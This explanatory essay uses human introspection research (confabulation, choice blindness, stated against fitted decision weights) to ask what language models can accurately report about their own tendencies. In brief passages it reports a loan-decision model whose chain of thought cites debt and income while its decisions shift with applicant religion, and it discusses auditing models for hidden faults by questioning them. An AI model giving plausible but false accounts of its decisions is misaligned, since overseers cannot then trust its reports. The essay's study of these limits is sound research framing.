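# Human introspection research as a guide to what AI models can report about themselves

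## What the human comparison claims

Research on introspection examines how well people can report what they tend to do and why. In the past few years, researchers have studied the same question in large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots. Some use the human findings to guess which of its own tendencies a model will be able to describe, starting from a contrast between two kinds of human case.

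*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review that AI researchers still cite when they doubt a self-description, includes two cases of people explaining their judgments. In one, a clinical psychologist diagnoses patients from their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. Her instructors taught her how much each score should count and that a high score on the schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, so she can cite that rule if a colleague asks why she judged a patient severely ill. In the other, a shopper picks the right-hand pair from a row of stockings and explains that it has the better knit. The pairs were identical and position influenced the choice, but no shopper mentioned it.

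The proposed counterpart of the clinician is a model that researchers trained to prefer risky options and that later described itself as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this result. The counterpart of the shopper is a model that Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested on loan applications in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). Its decisions changed depending on a sentence about the applicant's religion, while its written reasoning focused on debt and income.

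The human comparison can suggest hypotheses about models but can't confirm them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on tools that put a network's internal activity into words, draws the same parallel with Nisbett and Wilson's work and adds that people and these tools rely on different mechanisms.

### Terms for people

A self-report is a statement by a person or a model about its own tendencies, such as "I'm careful with money", or about the causes of its behaviour, such as "I turned the loan down because of the debt". Someone can be right about one without knowing the other. For example, a shopper might notice over the years that she always chooses the item on the right without knowing why.

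Confabulation is giving a false account of why one did something, without intending to deceive. The term comes from clinical work, where it also covers false memories. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on the everyday form, describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by damage to the front of his brain. He says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he says he adopted them, though they are his biological children. Henry is sincerely filling a gap in his memory with whatever seems plausible given what he still knows. The shopper who praises the knit does something similar with an undamaged brain.

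Philosophers disagree about how to define confabulation. Jefferson, writing on confabulation and rationalisation, treats poor grounding as essential and falsehood as usual but not necessary. Requiring falsehood is more practical for experiments, because experimenters can often check whether an account is false. It also lets researchers apply the word to language models without deciding whether the models' statements express beliefs.

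A taught rule is one that a person learned through explicit verbal instruction, such as the clinician's scoring rule or a card player's rule about when to trump. A diffuse influence is a factor, weak or strong, that shifts behaviour although nobody learned or adopted it as a rule. One example is the position of an item in a row. Nisbett and Wilson also list the order in which objects appear, the contrast with an object seen just before, and the effect of a number that a person happens to have in mind when estimating something.

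A habit is a response that repetition has tied to a situation, so it happens without a new decision. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) opens with a professor who tries to enter his building by the door he has used for years, even though he knows it is closed for renovations.

Labelling the clinician's case an "explicit habit" and the shopper's an "implicit habit" would blur the distinction psychologists make between a rule a person can state and a response that runs automatically. The rule is declarative knowledge. The response, on the account that Wood and colleagues defend, is an association in procedural memory between a context and an action, and the context can trigger it without help from any current goal. The earlier paper *Habits in everyday life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) describes the consequence for self-report, which is that a habit shows in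 what a person does but may never appear in their thoughts or stated intentions.

Either one can exist without the other. The professor can say that the door is shut, yet he still walks to it out of habit. A new clinician can recite the scoring rule before she has ever used it. After twenty years, she may reach a diagnosis at a glance, and her practice may differ somewhat from the rule she still recites.

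A sensible explanation of a habit can still be wrong about what caused the action on a given occasion. A driver who buckles her seat belt without thinking will probably say she did it for safety. Safety is a good reason to have the habit and may well be why she acquired it, but Wood and colleagues point out that a safety goal need not be active each time she reaches for the belt. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* starts from the suspicion that people generally favour such explanations, citing moods and other inner states for actions that were largely due to habit. Kruglanski and Szumowska, whom Wood and colleagues are answering, hold instead that goals drive all human action, including habits, so the professor's old goal of using that door briefly outweighed his new one. On their view, "for safety" would be a true account of the driver's action much more often. Wood and colleagues reply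 that this view can't be tested, because a defender can always propose another goal that nobody has measured.

### Terms for models

A language model first learns from a large amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a set of gambles in which the risky option is always the answer to imitate. A planted tendency, such as the preference for risky gambles, is a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model so that they know the right answer when they ask the model about it. An unplanted tendency arose from the model's general training without anyone aiming at it, as the loan model's sensitivity to religion presumably did. Arcuschin and colleagues call an unplanted tendency a bias, by which they mean only a systematic shift in decisions that may or may not be unfair.

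Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, such as a paragraph about debts and income before the word "reject". Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as an output that people can monitor, without assuming that it records the computation behind the decision. It also differs from an answer to a question about oneself. Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers first asked shoppers an open question about their reasons, then asked directly about position. A chain of thought that leaves out religion is at most like a reply to the open question, and it doesn't show how the model would answer if asked directly whether religion had made a difference.

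"Planted" tendencies in models don't match "taught" rules in humans as closely as the opening contrast suggests. The clinician heard her rule in words, but a model trained on examples of risky choices may never see a sentence stating the policy, even though the researchers planted it deliberately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) accordingly describes experiments of this kind as tests of whether models can articulate policies they learned implicitly. A planted tendency can therefore be more like a drilled habit than a rule learned from a lecture, so the human evidence on taught rules doesn't automatically apply to it.

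### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison bundles three claims, and an experiment can support one of them while leaving the others untouched.

- The taught-rule claim: people and models accurately report the rules that someone taught them.
- The missed-influence claim: they overlook diffuse influences and offer plausible reasons instead.
- The inward-look claim: when a report is accurate, the accuracy comes from looking inward at whatever produced the behaviour.

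To test the taught-rule claim, a researcher compares the rule a person states with the rule that fits her decisions. The clinician says how much she relies on each score, and the researcher estimates from a run of her diagnoses how much each score actually counted. To test the missed-influence claim, an experimenter changes one factor, holds the rest fixed, checks whether behaviour changes and then asks subjects why they acted as they did. The evidence must show both that subjects miss the influence and that they give a wrong reason, because a person could overlook an influence and admit to having no idea. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people readily admit this about memory. Someone who has just recalled his mother's maiden name can rarely say how he did it, beyond "it just came to me". But the same people readily explain their likes, choices and conduct towards others.

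Neither design tests the inward-look claim, which requires comparing a person's report with an outsider's. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as awareness only when it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given only a general description of the situation and the response. They accept versions of the taught-rule and missed-influence claims but deny that accurate reports about such processes come from looking inward. On their account, people answer "why" questions from causal theories, which are general beliefs about what usually causes what. People learn some of these from their culture as explicit rules (drivers stop because the light is changing) and others as loose assumptions (flowers put the recipient in a good mood). A few come from patterns people have noticed in their own past. When none of these helps, people look for a cause whose associations resemble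 those of the effect.

Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he drew on a general idea of why people enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies weren't there. He may be right, but a friend who knew the guest list and who his enemies were could have given the same answer without going to the party.

The taught-rule claim can therefore be true while the inward-look claim is false. If the clinician correctly states the weights she follows, she could have done so before seeing her first patient, by remembering what her instructors told her. Nisbett and Wilson remark that nobody would want to call that "prospective introspection". A classmate could state the same weights. A clinician whose practice has drifted from her training is a more informative case. If she reports the textbook weights, she is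 probably remembering the textbook. If she reports the weights she now uses, she has some other source, but it may only be her observation of her own past decisions, which an attentive secretary could have observed as well.

Causal theories also complicate the contrast between taught and diffuse. According to Nisbett and Wilson, reports are accurate when the real cause comes readily to mind and is a plausible cause of the response, with few plausible rivals available. Teaching is a good way to meet those conditions, but not the only one. A man who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, without having been taught to. If this account is right, the plausibility of the cause predicts whether a self-report is accurate, and whether someone trained the behavior in on purpose is only a rough proxy for that. A model could easily name a bias that nobody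 planted if human writing often discusses that bias, but could have trouble naming a planted oddity that has no familiar name.

Defining "inward" is an extra difficulty for models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reserves the word "introspection" for access to a model's own internal states, and uses terms such as "self-modelling" for accurate statements about how the model would respond to a given scenario. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model has information about itself that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. The second is that the report must rest on a representation of the model's own states, in addition to the states that do the task. They give the example of a model that labels a text as positive or negative in tone, which draws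 its answer from its internal states, as it does with every answer, but which nobody takes to be introspecting for that reason.

One looser definition of introspection, from Comsa and Shanahan, requires only that a causal process link the internal state to an accurate report of it. On that definition, a model that worked out its own habits from transcripts of its past answers could count as introspecting, even though any other reader of the transcripts might draw the same conclusion.

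So when a fine-tuned model correctly calls itself risk-seeking, its answer could have more than one source. Training may have given it a stored description of itself, which it retrieves much as the clinician retrieves her lecture. Singh and colleagues note this possibility for a closely related experiment. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* concludes more generally that accurate reports of behaviour often don't show that a model is introspecting, and looks inside the network for evidence that the behaviour and the report share a cause.

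### The practical stake

Questioning a model is an easy way to look for faults in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) lists questions for this purpose, including a request that the model audit itself for advice that works against a user's long-term interests and a question about what bias in its training affects its advice. To test whether such questions work, researchers need models whose faults they already know, and the obvious way to get such a model is to plant the fault. Suppose the questions then draw out the planted fault in nearly every test model. If models can describe planted tendencies and little else, that success depends on the kind of fault the researchers chose and is little evidence that the questions would find problems nobody planted, which are the ones a developer most needs to find. More test models of the same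 kind wouldn't help, because each would again contain a planted fault. The failure would also be hard to spot in use. If the missed-influence claim holds for models, a model with an unplanted bias would answer the audit question with a fluent and plausible reason, and a developer with no independent measure of its behaviour couldn't tell that reason from a correct one.

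## Experiments that change an influence and ask people about it

The evidence for the claim that people miss influences on their own behaviour comes mainly from experiments that vary one factor, measure its effect on what people do, and then ask them why they did it. People may deny an influence that the experiment found, or credit a factor that made no difference.

### Influences that people missed

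In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but when interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said it hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. They found the effect by accident, during a failed attempt to manipulate the smell of the garments. They aren't sure why it occurs, but one guess is that shoppers like to look over the whole range before choosing, which favours whatever they reach last.

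A comparison like this shows an effect on a group, but it rarely shows which members the feature affected. Some shoppers would have picked the right-most pair anyway, and they were correct to say that position made no difference to them.

In a study of word associations, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise pairs of words, some of which were meant to make a particular answer more likely later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned a pair when explaining an answer. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

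When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To check whether these reports showed awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the cue had influenced.

Suppose that 100 students learn the ocean-moon pair and 20 of them say "Tide". If 10 of every 100 students who haven't learned the pair also say it, the pair influenced about 10 students. If 5 students report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influences is 50%. If 24 do, the ratio is 240%, and at least 14 of them are wrong.

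The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cue had probably affected. Even a ratio of 100% would be weak evidence of awareness, because the students who reported an influence might not be the ones who were affected.

In another study, some people got cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person affects judgments of his particular traits. Both groups denied that their liking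 for the teacher had affected their ratings of his traits. Those who saw the cold version also said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older experiments. In one, people took a dummy pill and then received a series of electric shocks. The experimenters had told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are common reactions to shock. These people tolerated four times as much current as people who could attribute their symptoms only to the shock. Yet only three of the 12 said they had attributed any symptoms to the pill. A typical subject suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a teenager. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, subjects typically found it interesting and thought many people would react that way, but said they hadn't themselves.

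Nisbett and Wilson argue that something about the pill instructions must have made the difference, even if the experimenters' account of the mental process was wrong and the subjects were right to reject it. The subjects left the pill out of their own explanations altogether.

### Causes that people credited wrongly

When people fail to notice an influence, a sceptic could say that their reports are accurate but incomplete. That is harder to argue when people report an influence that had no effect.

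In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, 90 students watched a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

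People were more accurate about a badly focused projector, which also had no detectable effect. Only 27% said it had lowered a rating. Nisbett and Wilson describe this as the only reasonably accurate set of reports in their series.

An older problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier produced both errors at once. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people first saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.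 This casts doubt even on the correct reports, since the people who named the moving cord might have named the useless hint if they had seen it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that their own predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Most of the features they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant mattered. Even so, a set of situations chosen this way can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life.

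### Comparing subjects with observers

Readers who never saw the description of the crib predicted that it would have increased the story's impact, and those who did see it wrongly said that it had. This suggests that both groups were judging what ought to make a story moving. The causal theories that Nisbett and Wilson describe explain the similarity. A messy crib seems like something that would make a baby's death more upsetting, just as a power saw seems like something that would spoil a film.

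Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this idea more fully by adding an observer control, which compares subjects' reports with outsiders' guesses. They asked women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The files differed in five ways:

- whether they described the applicant as attractive
- whether she had excellent academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
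- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

Each reader then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how much each factor had affected each judgment. The observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked her.

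The researchers compared the average reported effect of each factor with its actual effect, which they calculated from the difference between readers whose files included it and readers whose files didn't. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported effects rose and fell in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 would mean that there was no such relation.

| Judgment | Subjects' reports and true effects | Subjects' reports and observers' predictions |
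|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The subjects were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this, because the culture has clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. For the other three judgments, the subjects' reports had little or no relation to the true effects, and the observers did no better.

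The agreement on intelligence doesn't prove that the subjects and observers reached their answers in the same way. The subjects could have looked inward while the observers relied on a theory, and both could have been right. The shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method, because people who were looking inward would have no obvious reason to make the same errors as people who had never read the file.

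The statistics have weaknesses. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, so one unusual result could change it a great deal. Averages also hide differences between people. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody could measure how much the spilled coffee had affected her in particular, and some readers may have been right about themselves even though the average was wrong. Critics later argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of this one gave clear evidence that subjects did have access to their mental processes.

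### When reports should be accurate

The experiments above fail to meet Nisbett and Wilson's conditions for an accurate report (a memorable, plausible cause with few competing explanations) in different ways. The students could remember the word pairs, but a memorised pair doesn't seem like a reason to think of a detergent. The position of a pair of stockings seems an absurd reason to think it well made, while its knit seems a good one. The power saw was easy to remember and a plausible distraction, so people blamed it even though it had no effect.

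Some experiments meet the conditions. In one kind of learning study, people say whatever words come to mind, and the experimenter murmurs "uh-huh" after certain kinds, such as plural nouns. People then start to say more of those words. Early researchers thought that participants didn't notice why, but later researchers questioned participants more thoroughly and concluded that everyone who had learned was aware of the connection. Nisbett and Wilson find this unsurprising, because the murmur was almost the only thing that happened and approval is an obvious reason to repeat something.

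The conditions also predict more errors in some circumstances. After a delay, people may forget the real cause and give a more stereotyped explanation. They may overlook the absence of something, such as a friendly gesture, even though that absence led them to think someone disliked them. They also tend to look for causes as big as the effect. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated room.

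Nisbett and Wilson accept that people sometimes explain their own behaviour better than an observer could. A man may know that he hates it when strangers slap him on the back. An 18-year-old may correctly say that a loud band made a party better, while a 40-year-old observer who imagines himself there predicts the opposite. They think these advantages come from knowing private facts or having a better theory, and don't require observing the mental process itself. The band example also shows that a fair control needs observers from the subject's own culture. Otherwise, the subject may do better only because she knows that culture.

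Nisbett and Wilson make a similar distinction to explain why introspection feels so reliable. People do know many private things, including their sensations, their plans and what they are paying attention to, and they easily mistake this for knowledge of the process that produced a choice. Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will feel most certain when a cause is obvious and plausible, even if it had no effect. If so, someone's confidence in their explanation is weak evidence that it is true.

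### Choice blindness

Another group of experiments changes the outcome of a choice after the person has made it. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues invited 180 shoppers at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, to taste two jams and smell two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside. While one experimenter talked to the shopper, the other quietly turned the jars upside down. The shopper then sampled what she thought was her favourite again and explained why she preferred it, but the sample was now the jam or tea she had rejected. For each shopper, the experimenters switched either the jams or the teas, but not both.

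Shoppers objected at once in about 14% of the switched trials. In another 6% or 7%, they said at the end that they had noticed something. In about 12%, they said only that the taste or smell was different the second time, for instance stronger or sweeter. If all of these count as detections, shoppers detected about a third of the switches. Even for very different flavours, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, from 2005, people detected no more than 26% of the switches.

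Hall and colleagues expected shoppers to pay more attention if they could take their chosen product home. But the offer made no difference for jam, and for tea, detection was lower among people who expected the gift (20%) than among those who didn't (46%).

When researchers secretly hand a shopper the jam she rejected and she explains why she chose it, her explanation can't be based on the process that led to her choice. If she praises its bitterness, for instance, bitterness can't be why she picked the sweet one. This shows that people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, and researchers have since tried similar swaps on language models. But the jam swap doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nothing has been swapped. The shopper may have known why she liked the first jam and lost track of which jam it was.

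She may also have noticed the switch and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) reports two experiments that tested for this, with 64 participants in all. In the first, people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer. On eight of the 30 trials, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice. The researchers measured people's pupils, which widen with arousal and surprise. Pupils widened on the switched trials whether or not people reported the switch, and people also failed to report switches that they had detected. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the switch but hesitate to say so, perhaps for social reasons. Someone who is handed a jam and told it was her choice may think it more polite to go along than to accuse the experimenter of a trick.

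Someone who knowingly goes along with a switch isn't confabulating, because she isn't sincere, so the share of switches that people fail to report is only an upper limit on how often they were fooled. How far the true figure falls below that limit is uncertain. A person's pupils could react to a mismatch she never became aware of. People who identified the switched trials afterwards had already been told about the trick, so some may have worked out only then which trials were switched. Grassi and colleagues also caution that some of their comparisons had few participants. In the first experiment, only 11 people had usable data for trials without any report.

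### Asking a better question

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report information they paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory. The most reliable method is to have people think aloud during a task. Asking immediately afterwards can also work if the question is about a particular occasion. If a researcher waits too long, or asks about something the person never paid attention to, the person has to work out an answer instead of remembering one.

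One of their examples shows how a researcher can produce a false report by insisting on an answer. A boy had learned to tell from visual patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he described a difference that didn't match the real signals.

Ericsson and Simon find several faults in the questions behind the 1977 results. People could answer some of the questions without remembering anything. If an experimenter says, "I notice that you took more shock than average" and asks why, the subject may reasonably think the experimenter wants a theory. Other questions were about why two groups behaved differently, but each person had been in only one group and so couldn't remember the reason. In other studies, researchers asked people how they would have reacted to a situation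 they had never been in, or waited so long to question them that the relevant information had probably left short-term memory.

They also cite experiments in which people's reports matched their behaviour almost perfectly. In one card-sorting study, before each move, people stated the rule they were using, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. In another, the reasons people gave were consistent with where they had placed the card on all but two of 1,962 trials.

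These results show that people can describe a rule they are deliberately applying, but they provide much less evidence about whether people can report the influences in the 1977 studies. A shopper who thinks aloud about stockings will mention the knit if she is thinking about it, but thinking aloud won't reveal the effect of the stockings' position if position never enters her thoughts.

Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson on more than *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* suggests when it treats their dispute as typical of polarised views on introspection. Ericsson and Simon say that most of the 1977 findings are fully consistent with their model, and that they would expect people to be able to report just those private facts that Nisbett and Wilson allow people to know. The two sides disagree about what the failures mean. Nisbett and Wilson take them as grounds to doubt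 that people have direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Ericsson and Simon reply that the studies never established what people were paying attention to, so a failure to answer later doesn't show that people were unaware at the time. They called for new studies to find out.

### Newer tests of awareness

In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people in two studies covering 11 classic biases. These included the halo effect and the anchoring effect, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Each task induced one bias, and participants then said whether and how they thought it had influenced them. Across the tasks, their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45. Many participants were almost perfectly aware of their biases.

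This is hard to reconcile with the view that people are inherently blind to such influences, and Morris and colleagues reject that view. But the relationship is modest. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in people's reports account for about 9% of the variation in actual influence, and a correlation of 0.45 means about 20%. The correlations also don't show how people became aware of the influence. Someone might notice that an arbitrary number was affecting her estimate, or she might simply know that arbitrary numbers tend to do this. A well-informed observer could know that too, without knowing anything about her.

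Other recent experiments have found both accurate and inaccurate reports. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people took account of sources that they knew to be only 50% reliable. When asked, they acknowledged this influence, and they reported more of it when more of the unreliable sources favoured their choice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people worked with several algorithms and then rated how much each had influenced them. They said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

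Nisbett and Wilson's conditions fit both results reasonably well. A source with a stated reliability is easy to remember and obviously relevant to the choice. People may well think that good advice is more likely to sway them than bad advice, which would lead them to underestimate the biased algorithm's influence.

### A failure to pay attention

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, offers another explanation for missed influences. The title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on a task failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though they could see the gorilla easily once they looked for it. Morris suggests that people may miss many mental processes in the same way, because their attention is elsewhere, and calls this internal inattentional blindness.

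Suppose someone judges how common murder is by how easily examples come to mind. She may not notice that she is doing this, but Morris thinks she might if she paid attention to how she reached the estimate. He claims only that she could observe the larger steps, such as searching for cases and judging how easily they came, and not how her brain retrieves each example. Those steps would still be as much detail as psychologists gave when they first described this shortcut.

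Morris's account and Ericsson and Simon's both predict that people will report poorly on things they normally ignore. Morris adds that people could learn to attend to some of these things and then report them accurately, so a failure in an ordinary experiment wouldn't show a permanent limit.

Much of the support for this idea comes from practices that already assume something like it. Cognitive behavioural therapists teach patients to notice automatic thoughts, and meditation teachers claim to train attention. Their clients often say they have become more aware of their own minds, but a person can feel more self-aware without being more accurate. Morris cites a few findings that are more objective. People who had been through guided interviews, in which a trained interviewer helps them focus on their experience, showed less choice blindness. In another study, people practised judging whether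 their answers on a perception task were correct, and got feedback on how accurate those judgments were. Their judgments became more accurate, and the improvement carried over to a memory task.

Morris calls this evidence "suggestive at best". Nobody has shown that attention made the difference, and people may just have become better at guessing about themselves. He also explains why telling people to introspect harder probably wouldn't work. Mental events can pass in a fraction of a second, and people have to attend to them while also doing the task. When asked about their thoughts, people tend to give justifications and general beliefs instead of describing them. Interviewers can spend more than half an hour helping a person describe a single moment.

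In the test Morris proposes, researchers would first help people attend to a particular process, either with a specific cue or through general training, and then compare their reports with objective evidence of it. If the reports became more accurate, the researchers would have to show that people hadn't just acquired a better theory. Morris suggests trying this with the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. People usually deny that familiarity affected them and credit some feature of the thing itself.

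The third step is the hardest, because teaching people to look for the effect of familiarity also tells them that familiarity has an effect. An observer control could help, in which researchers give observers the same information about familiarity but no training in attending to their own reactions. If the observers predicted people's preferences as accurately as the trained people explained them, the training might have improved only the trained people's theory of how familiarity affects preferences. If the trained people did better, particularly at telling which of their own choices familiarity had affected, that would be evidence that they had learned to notice something the observers couldn't see.

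## How well people report taught rules, decision weights and habits

Nisbett and Wilson found one group, professionals trained in how to make particular judgments, who could partly explain those judgments. Their evidence was a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In most of the studies, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients or stockbrokers judged stocks from figures such as growth potential and earnings ratio. The researchers then compared the weight each expert said he gave each figure with the weight calculated from his judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein thought the experts had done poorly, because every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all of the studies found some agreement.

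They attribute this agreement to memory of taught rules, and they expect similar accuracy from admissions officials and from mechanics deciding whether a car has ignition or carburettor trouble. They expect reports to be most accurate where colleagues keep telling a person how well she is following the rules. Such feedback could make her report more accurate without improving her self-knowledge, because it brings her behaviour closer to the rule she recites.

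To find out whether experts know anything beyond the rules, Nisbett and Wilson proposed three "causal theory controls". Researchers could ask an expert:

- before he sees any cases, how much weight he will give each factor
- how much weight an average, ideal or particular colleague gives it
- how much weight his teachers told him to give it

They would then check whether his report about himself predicts his actual weights any better than these answers do. Nisbett and Wilson suspected it would do little or no better. A stockbroker's description of how the broker at the next desk makes judgments might fit his own judgments as well as his description of himself does.

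### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

An attribute weight is how strongly one feature of an option affects a choice. To estimate someone's weights, researchers have her make many choices between options that differ in several ways at once. Suppose a renter compares flats on price, size, kitchen and quietness, and each flat has a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each feature. In the standard model, a flat's value to her is a weighted sum:

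value = (price weight × price score) + (size weight × size score) + …

Suppose her weights are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for size and 0.1 for each of the other two. Flat A scores 0.8 on price and 0.2 on size, flat B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and they score the same on the other two. Price puts A ahead by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and size puts B ahead by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so A leads by 0.04 overall.

People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model turns this lead into a probability:

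probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

β is larger for people who follow their weights more consistently. If β is 10, a lead of 0.04 gives a 60% chance of choosing A, and a lead of 0.3 gives a 95% chance.

In a real study, the researchers don't know the weights, so a computer searches for the weights that make the renter's choices most probable. If she kept choosing B in pairs like this one, the computer would give more weight to size and less to price. The features also have to vary independently. If the large flats were always the expensive ones, the researchers couldn't tell whether she chose a small flat because of its price or its size.

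The renter then states the weights she thinks she used, and the researchers compare them with the fitted ones. Researchers have also made this comparison with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, after training it to use particular decision weights. In the invented example below, an observer who has never met the renter also guesses her weights.

| | Price | Size | Kitchen | Quietness | Correlation with fitted weights |
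|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Renter's stated weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Observer's guess | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

The renter's correlation is based on each weight's distance from the average, which is 0.25 in every row. Multiplying each fitted distance by the matching stated distance and adding the results gives 0.09. The squared distances add up to 0.11 for the fitted weights and 0.09 for the stated ones, so the correlation is 0.09 / √(0.11 × 0.09), or about 0.90.

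A correlation of 0.90 isn't enough to show special access, because the observer reached 0.94 and may only have known that renters tend to care most about price and then size. The high correlation for judgments of intelligence in the job-applicant study isn't enough either.

The choice of measure also matters. The renter and the observer tie on average error, since both are wrong by 0.05 per weight. Someone who stated weights of 0.375, 0.275, 0.175 and 0.175 would get a correlation of 1 even though every number was wrong, because correlation does not measure whether the differences between weights are the right size.

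The comparison also assumes that the model describes how the person decides. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks based on 11 factors. Both did substantial configural processing, in which the importance of one factor depends on another. For example, a broker might worry about debt only when earnings are falling. No single weight for debt would describe his rule, so a researcher who relied on simple weights might count him as mistaken even if he explained it correctly.

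Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, list other problems with the early studies. Simple models treated more of a feature as always better or always worse, but a buyer may want a house that is neither tiny nor huge. Many studies also required more than 100 judgments, which probably tired people and pushed them to decide on one feature alone. Cash and Oppenheimer used a technique from market research that needs only about a dozen choices per person. In their first study, people chose among three homes 14 times and then reported their weights, and 239 of them repeated the procedure a day or two later. The measures were reliable across the two sessions. In a later study, people who scored better on some of these measures were also happier with their choices.

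### Weights that nobody taught

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied preferences that people hadn't learned from a textbook. Their five studies included 1,144 US adults. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two real films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the film's plot. People who chose between films later had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. The instructions asked everyone to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't mention that they would have to report it.

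Morris and colleagues allowed for the shortcuts people often take. Some people choose on a single attribute. Others give equal weight to every attribute they consider relevant, or note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts, their combinations and the full weighted sum made six possible methods, and the researchers used a computer to estimate which one each person had used. Only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody did, so they may have underestimated how well people understood how they made choices. The researchers also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

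The table gives the average correlation between fitted weights and reports. The observers' figures come from two further studies, in which other people tried to work out the choosers' weights.

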